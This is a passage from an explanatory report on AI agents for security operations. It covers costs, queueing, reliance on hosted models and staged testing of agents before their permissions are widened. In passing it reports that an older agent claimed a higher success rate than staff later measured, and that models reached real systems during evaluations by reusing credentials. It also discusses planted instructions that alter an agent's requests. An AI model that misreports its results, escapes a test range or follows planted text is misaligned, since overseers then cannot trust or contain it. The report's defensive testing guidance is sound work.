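Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, tested an agent that traces an alert back to the attacker's point of entry. With the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, an investigation used 379,000 tokens and cost about $0.10, or $0.26 per million tokens. At that price, 500 million tokens a day would cost $130. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) found an earlier DeepSeek model nearly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at a fifteenth of the cost. If the same ratio applied here, Claude Sonnet 4 would cost about $2,000 a day.

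But 50,000 tokens is probably too low. Li and colleagues' agent used between 268,000 and 482,000, depending on the model. At 379,000 tokens each, 10,000 investigations would cost about $1,000 a day even at the lower price. Freitas and Gharib report a median token cost of $2.04 per incident. At that rate, 10,000 incidents would cost $20,400, but the total would probably be higher because one incident in 20 cost more than $7.82.

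Using more tokens does not guarantee better results. Li and colleagues' agent restricts the model to prepared types of database query and found the right point of entry in 92.2% of cases. The SOC's older system let the model search more freely, used about 560,000 tokens and succeeded in 61.1%. When staff checked the older system's work, they found a much lower success rate than it had reported. Nobody can read 10,000 reports a day, so Li and colleagues had staff check ten at random. That is enough to measure accuracy over a few months but too few to catch most individual errors.

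An attack can overwhelm a system that easily handles normal traffic. Suppose the company can run 600 investigations an hour and needs 417 on average, and an attack triggers 3,000 an hour for two hours. These 6,000 investigations use 300 million tokens, which cost about $80 at the lower price and $1,200 at the higher. The delay is much more serious, because 4,800 investigations are still waiting when the two hours end. The last of them will start eight hours later, and clearing the backlog will take 26 hours at normal traffic.

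A filter that uses little computing power could prevent most of this. If ordinary software merged repeated alerts and removed 90% of the surge, only 300 an hour would reach the agents, and no backlog would form. In the SOC that Li and colleagues studied, filtering and merging reduced thousands of alerts a day to hundreds. The filter should still pass on a sample of what it removes, because an attacker may hide a real intrusion among thousands of similar alerts.

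A priority queue helps with the remaining alerts. At a capacity of 600 four-minute investigations an hour, 40 run at once and one finishes about every six seconds. An agent can therefore start investigating an urgent alert about the payment server within seconds, even with 4,800 others waiting. But intruders often begin on an unimportant laptop, so an alert should move up the queue as it ages or as related alerts arrive.

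Extra computing for the language model may not shorten an investigation much. Microsoft's agent takes a median of 28 minutes to investigate an incident, almost as long as CrowdStrike's average breakout time. Collecting and condensing telemetry takes 89% of that time on average, so doubling the model's speed would save only about a minute and a half. Such an agent is useful for finding what other tools missed, but containment requires a faster one.

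### Dependence on hosted models

Many agents rely on a model hosted by another company, which may limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. At 50,000 tokens each, 600 investigations an hour need 500,000 tokens a minute, and the surge of 3,000 needs 2.5 million. A limit that is generous on a normal day could therefore cause the backlog during an attack. If attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software, many customers may also need extra capacity at the same time.

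Outages are rarer but stop everything. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such services would both be down for only about half a minute a year if they failed independently, but they don't if they use the same cloud provider or the company reaches both through one internet connection. An intruder who cuts that connection cuts off access to every hosted model at once.

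Providers also build in safeguards that can block legitimate defensive work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this happening during the company's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

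This account comes from one company, Hugging Face, which does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. But the problem is likely to recur, because evidence of an attack contains the attack's commands. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials and attackers' data in-house. It does not argue against safeguards on hosted models.

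Trusted-access schemes are meant to reduce such refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May:

- Default access to GPT-5.5 has the standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, writing detection rules and testing patches.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model in limited preview, is for specialised work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

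In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw to check that a fix works. The default model refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but will not run it against a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes it and runs it. OpenAI still blocks malicious activity such as stealing credentials or exploiting other people's systems.

The scheme could help in a case like Hugging Face's, because it permits malware analysis. But a company has to pass the checks before an incident, and OpenAI does not report how often verified defenders still get refusals. A SOC should test its access with logs from past intrusions. Its agents also need to record a refusal as a failed step, since an agent that treats a refusal as an empty search result might dismiss a real attack.

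Trusted access doesn't protect against outages, so a company still needs a fallback. Models it can host itself are often good enough for investigations. Li and colleagues' agent found the right point of entry in 85.7% of cases with a self-hosted version of Qwen3.5, only 6.5 percentage points below the agent's best result. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, a local copy of Llama 3.1 found 81% of what it should have, compared with 71% for a smaller model specialised in security.

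But a fallback model may be easier to manipulate, as Llama 3.3 70B was in Shah's tests. The gate should let the fallback only investigate and recommend unless the company has tested it as thoroughly as the main model. Fixed playbooks could keep isolating workstations in the meantime, as they would during an emergency stop.

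## Testing an agent before widening its permissions

A new agent should begin with no power to change anything and gain permissions for one class of action at a time. Before the first test, the company has to define a harmful action as one that does damage it never agreed to, such as stopping payments or cutting off a server on weak evidence. Isolating a clean laptop should not count, because the threshold rule can require isolation at a 5% probability of theft, and at that level 19 in 20 isolations are mistaken by design.

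### Five stages

A replay of past incidents takes fewer resources than any other test. The agent receives old telemetry in its original order and with its original delays, and the permission gate records each request without carrying it out. Staff then compare the requests with what investigators eventually established. The recordings need to include many ordinary days, including a year-end audit, because most of what the agent reads in use will be harmless. The recorded events don't change in response to the agent's requests, so a replay tests its judgement and first response but not a plan of several steps. For example, if the agent asks to isolate an accountant's laptop at 2:05, the recorded attacker still reaches the file server at 2:20. The company's own unpublished incidents are better test material than famous ones, because a language model may have been trained on reports of the latter.

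A simulation reacts to the agent's actions, and it can reproduce rare conditions thousands of times, such as the gate failing during an intrusion or both payment servers coming under suspicion at once. The simulated attacker has to vary as well, since two of the best CAGE defenders lost about six times as many points when researchers made the attacker harsher.

The third stage is a cyber range, an isolated network of real operating systems and security products on which people stage attacks. There the agent has to work with tools that queue an order instead of rejecting it, and with restorations that take an hour. The range's isolation also needs checking, because Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A range should therefore have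 no route to the internet and no password that works anywhere else.

In the fourth stage, the agent reads live telemetry and sends requests, but the gate blocks them all. Analysts handle every incident as usual and don't see the agent's verdicts, because these would influence their own. This stage provides good evidence about false alarms but little about missed attacks, since a company with 20 intrusions a year will have only about five in three months. Authorised testers can stage intrusions to provide more cases. Staff also have to work out what each blocked action would have done, for instance by checking which connections a server used during the half hour for which the agent asked to isolate it.

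Finally, the company lets the agent take one class of action on a few dozen workstations during office hours. The company then extends this permission to more machines, to nights and to other classes of action in separate steps. Success at isolating workstations is no evidence that the agent can safely disable administrators' accounts.

The pass marks below are suggestions, and a hospital would want stricter ones.

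| Stage | Evidence needed to pass | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Finds at least as many past intrusions as the SOC did, and no later; notices when staff remove a log source | A request for a forbidden action, or a planted instruction that changes a request |
| Simulation | Similar results from several random starts and against attackers its developers never used | Heavy losses against one new attacker |
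| Cyber range | Contains attacks by human testers in time; every rollback and emergency stop works | A failed rollback, or any route around the gate |
| Observation of the live network | Few enough harmful requests over a full business cycle, including payroll and quarter-end | A harmful request, or telemetry unlike that of the earlier stages |
| Limited action | Measured effects match the predicted ones; wrong isolations stay within what the help desk can handle | One harmful action, or a cap reached without an outbreak |

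Any failure should also add a permanent case to the replay set, so that later versions face it again.

When the model changes, the agent goes back to the first stage. Staff can automate the replay and the simulation, so these may take only days. The new model can then observe the live network while the old one keeps its permissions. Staff can concentrate on the alerts where the two disagree. This only works if the supplier keeps each version of the model unchanged. If a hosted model changed under the same name, the company would be running an agent it had never tested.

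Some evidence suggests that changing an agent's model need not reduce its skill. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, on a trial of frontier models in government cyber defence, reports that many leading models scan code about equally well when the task is well designed. But scanning code changes nothing on a live system, and the models that Shah tested on planted commands differed enormously. A company can expect similar skill from a new model but still has to test from scratch whether it stays within its limits.

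New instructions, tools or telemetry formats also change the agent's behaviour, so they need the same tests. Lists of known threats change too often for those tests, but an automatic replay before each update, followed by release to a few machines at a time, would catch many faults of the kind that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

### The AICA prototype and the NATO trial

AICARA has reached the third stage. In *Case Study A*, Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues (2023) describe AICAproto21, a prototype that an international working group built from open-source software during 2021. It could respond to a sign of an attack with a defensive action. The group concentrated on the framework, so it tried few scenarios and left knowledge representation and automated reasoning for later. AICARA's agent needs these capabilities to predict what its actions will do. The prototype therefore showed that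 developers could connect the parts, but did not show that the agent could choose well between responses.

Blakely and colleagues built the prototype as containers, packages that each hold a program and the files it needs. This made the prototype easy to scale and probably easy to move between platforms, but it was difficult to find a general way to connect it to varied outside systems. Running several containers at once would also strain low-power machines such as drones, so a range test for a drone's agent should run on the drone's own hardware. They leave open whether a single purpose-built program would save enough resources to justify the extra work.

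*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 test of a prototype agent in Tallinn. Six teams had objectives that included stopping the other teams from achieving theirs. Each team also monitored a simulated power micro-grid, a small local electricity system that supported its network. Three randomly chosen teams had the agent. The researchers measured total system uptime and collected the teams' own reports.

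The trial revealed ways to improve the agent's automated responses, its interaction with operators and future exercises. In their summary of the experiment, Blakely and colleagues do not claim that teams with the agent kept their systems running longer.

Six teams could hardly have settled that question. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so if the agent made no difference, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places one time in 20. Even this most favourable ranking would only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With eight teams, the four that had the agent would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. Each team could also play twice, once with the agent and once without, which would reduce the effect of differences in the teams' skill.

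The teams' results also depended on one another. If the agent freed a team's operators to attack, a rival's uptime might fall, and the agent would appear to have improved the defence even if it had not contained any attacks. The teams knew whether they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports. Uptime also does not show whether an attacker or the defence caused an outage.

Still, unlike most of the evidence on defensive agents, the trial had random assignment, human opponents and a simulated physical process that could fail. It was a good way to find faults in the prototype. A company deciding whether to let an agent isolate a server would need many more trials of that action.

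### From the laboratory to operations

The 2023 roadmap by Lohn and colleagues, from two policy research centres, CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSET at Georgetown University, covers the whole route from simulator to live network. Its authors interviewed 23 experts and concluded that useful autonomous defence was still years away. From the interviews they drew six requirements, each of which can become a test:

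- Adaptability. Staff add a method of attack that appeared after the developers finished the agent.
- Auditability. A reviewer who was not present reconstructs a decision from the records alone.
- Directability. An operator redirects the agent in the middle of a plan, then stops it.
- Observability. An operator states which machines the agent has isolated and why, using only the display.
- Security. Testers try to steal, alter or take over the agent.
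- Transferability. The agent defends a network that differs from the one it trained on.

Transferability was the furthest from being met, because the training environments were small. In the second CAGE Challenge, the defender had 158 possible actions across 13 computers, and the winning agent considered only 36 of them. For comparison, ten computers that each run ten programs, with ten security settings per program, have 1,000 settings to change. Lohn and colleagues note that the agent that mastered the video game Dota 2 could consider about 80,000 actions, so the method could be scaled up. They expected a real network to need many separate agents, each with a narrower job.

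They recommended larger simulations, publicly supported test ranges, shared data and more competitions. They also wanted policymakers to set targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness, with higher targets for agents allowed to make riskier decisions, much like the levels of automation for cars. Most of the people they interviewed regarded partial autonomy as a necessary step towards full autonomy.

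Progress since then has been uneven. The fourth CAGE Challenge, which began in 2024, provided a larger simulation and another competition. Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, ended its four-year programme on autonomous cyber defence in March 2025. Its newsletter, ARCD (2025), listed plans to use two of the programme's tools with the Defence Cyber Range and to run user trials of others. These were only opportunities, but they were the kind of step from simulator to range that the roadmap called for.

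Research has also moved towards language models. Cyber Exchange's *Contribute to Research on AI and Autonomous Cyber Defence System* (2025) invited people to take part in a Turing Institute and NCSC study of these models in autonomous defence, including whether existing security documents can make them more reliable. Language-model agents have since been deployed in some live networks, such as the telecoms operator's 5G core, without publicly passing through the roadmap's stages. The roadmap had agents trained by reinforcement learning in mind, and in 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no such policy in production.

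The UK government has committed £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. The NCSC will provide the platform and data while industry builds the defensive tools, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* explains. An organisation that joins could therefore run one company's agent on another body's platform, and neither supplier's tests would cover the combination on the organisation's own network.

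There are still no targets for how reliable an agent must be before it may take a given action alone. The NCSC's method of rating actions estimates the risk of an action but does not set such a target.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Any such target has to deal with rare events. If an agent causes harm in a fraction p of its actions, the chance that n independent trials all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

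(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. An agent that takes 200 actions a day could then still cause 0.2 harmful actions a day, or one every five days. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

To rule out more than one harmful action a year at 200 actions a day, the company would need about 219,000 trials without a harmful action. Observing that many on a live network at the same pace would take three years, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then. The company therefore cannot be highly confident that harm is rare by counting trials alone, and has to limit the damage each harmful action can do.

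Several common mistakes make the bound look better than it is:

- Mixing actions. If only ten of the 3,000 trials involved isolating a server, the bound for that action is 26%, whatever happened in the other 2,990.
- Counting repeats. If the trials are 30 variations on each of 100 incidents, the evidence may be worth only 100 trials, as with the repeated texts in Shah's test. The bound is then 3%, or six harmful actions a day.
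- Missing harm. If staff notice only 80% of harmful actions, 3,000 apparently clean trials give a bound of 0.125%, or one every four days.
- Testing until the agent passes. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean run. If its developers make trivial changes and repeat the test 14 times, it has about an even chance of passing at least once.

One harmful action in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. Developers may repair the fault and start a new count, but they should use fresh trials and also report the failed run.

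### Attackers who adapt

The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble the situations the agent will meet, but an attacker can choose those situations. If one in 10,000 of the log entries an attacker could write makes the agent shut down a healthy server, a test with 3,000 random entries has a 74% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who tries 10,000 entries has a 63% chance of finding one that works and can then reuse it, so the rate of harm on the live network depends on how often the attacker wants a shutdown.

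Trying 10,000 entries no longer takes much work. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes agentic offensive frameworks, which AI agents use to carry out intrusions, adapting as they go. The US agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks by November 2026. In the article, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to reserve close attention for valuable targets, whereas agents can examine everyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* notes that the frameworks mostly exploit simple weaknesses such as leaked credentials. Neither article describes an attack on a defensive agent, but the same persistence would help attackers search for flaws in one.

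The NCSC's advice in Infosecurity Magazine includes limiting the rate of requests and using decoys to use up an attacking agent's time and attempts. Both would slow such a search on the company's own network, but they would not stop an attacker who buys a copy of the same defensive agent and practises on it in private.

Testers should therefore search for flaws the way an attacker would, revising each attempt based on how the agent responds. A whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If 30 independent campaigns with the same budget all fail, the upper bound on a similar campaign's chance of success is about 10%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker with ten times the budget or a better idea. The gate's fixed limits matter more here than any measured rate, because a cap of 50 on the number of computers the agent can isolate holds whichever log entry the attacker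 discovers.

### Proving that an action is low-risk

The NCSC wants stronger evidence than a measured rate for the actions it would automate first. According to ITPro, Chismon called for deterministic proof that they are low risk. Such a proof shows that an action cannot cause a certain kind of harm under stated conditions, which trials cannot show even if none of them causes that harm. Two questions that Chismon posed in September 2026, a month before the NCSC introduced the AI chapter of its research problem book, illustrate what a proof would involve.

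An agent could close an unused remote-access route without cutting anyone off if the organisation knew every route its clients use. Traffic logs alone are weak evidence of that knowledge. If a route has had no connections for 90 days, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of a connection on any given day, and a supplier that connects only for the annual audit would not appear if the audit fell outside that period. For firm evidence, the organisation would also need to show that the logs cover every entrance and that its network settings permit only the known routes.

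The other question is whether AI can examine a system and its compiled programs and determine every network call the system could ever make. If the payment program can contact only three addresses, blocking a fourth cannot break it, even when it does something unusual. Knowing this would remove much of the uncertainty in C, the harm an action does in the threshold rule. If C is close to zero, the agent can block the address on quite weak evidence of an intrusion.

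Such proofs are difficult to obtain. No general procedure can determine exactly what every program will do, so a safe analysis has to include some calls that the program might never make. The agent would then hold back from some harmless blocks, which is better than making harmful ones. Programs may also read addresses from a settings file or load extra code while running. The proof has to cover those files too, and it is no longer valid when any of them changes. The gate could store a fingerprint of each file and go back to requiring a person's approval when one no longer matches.

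A language model can be wrong or follow planted text, so the AI's own statement that a block is safe would not be a proof. The AI could instead produce the list of possible calls and its reasoning, and ordinary software could check them step by step. A valid proof would hold against an adaptive attacker because it covers every input within its conditions. The proof would not show that the block stops the intruder, so the company would still need the staged tests to find out whether the agent's defence works.

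Chismon expects such proofs to help with automated hardening, which means closing off what attackers could use before they arrive. Roth proposes a similar approach called "defensive minimalism", which requires a reason for keeping each port, plugin and long-lived credential. He told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. If an agent can prove that nobody needs a port, it can close the port before an attack, when the server's owner still has time to object.
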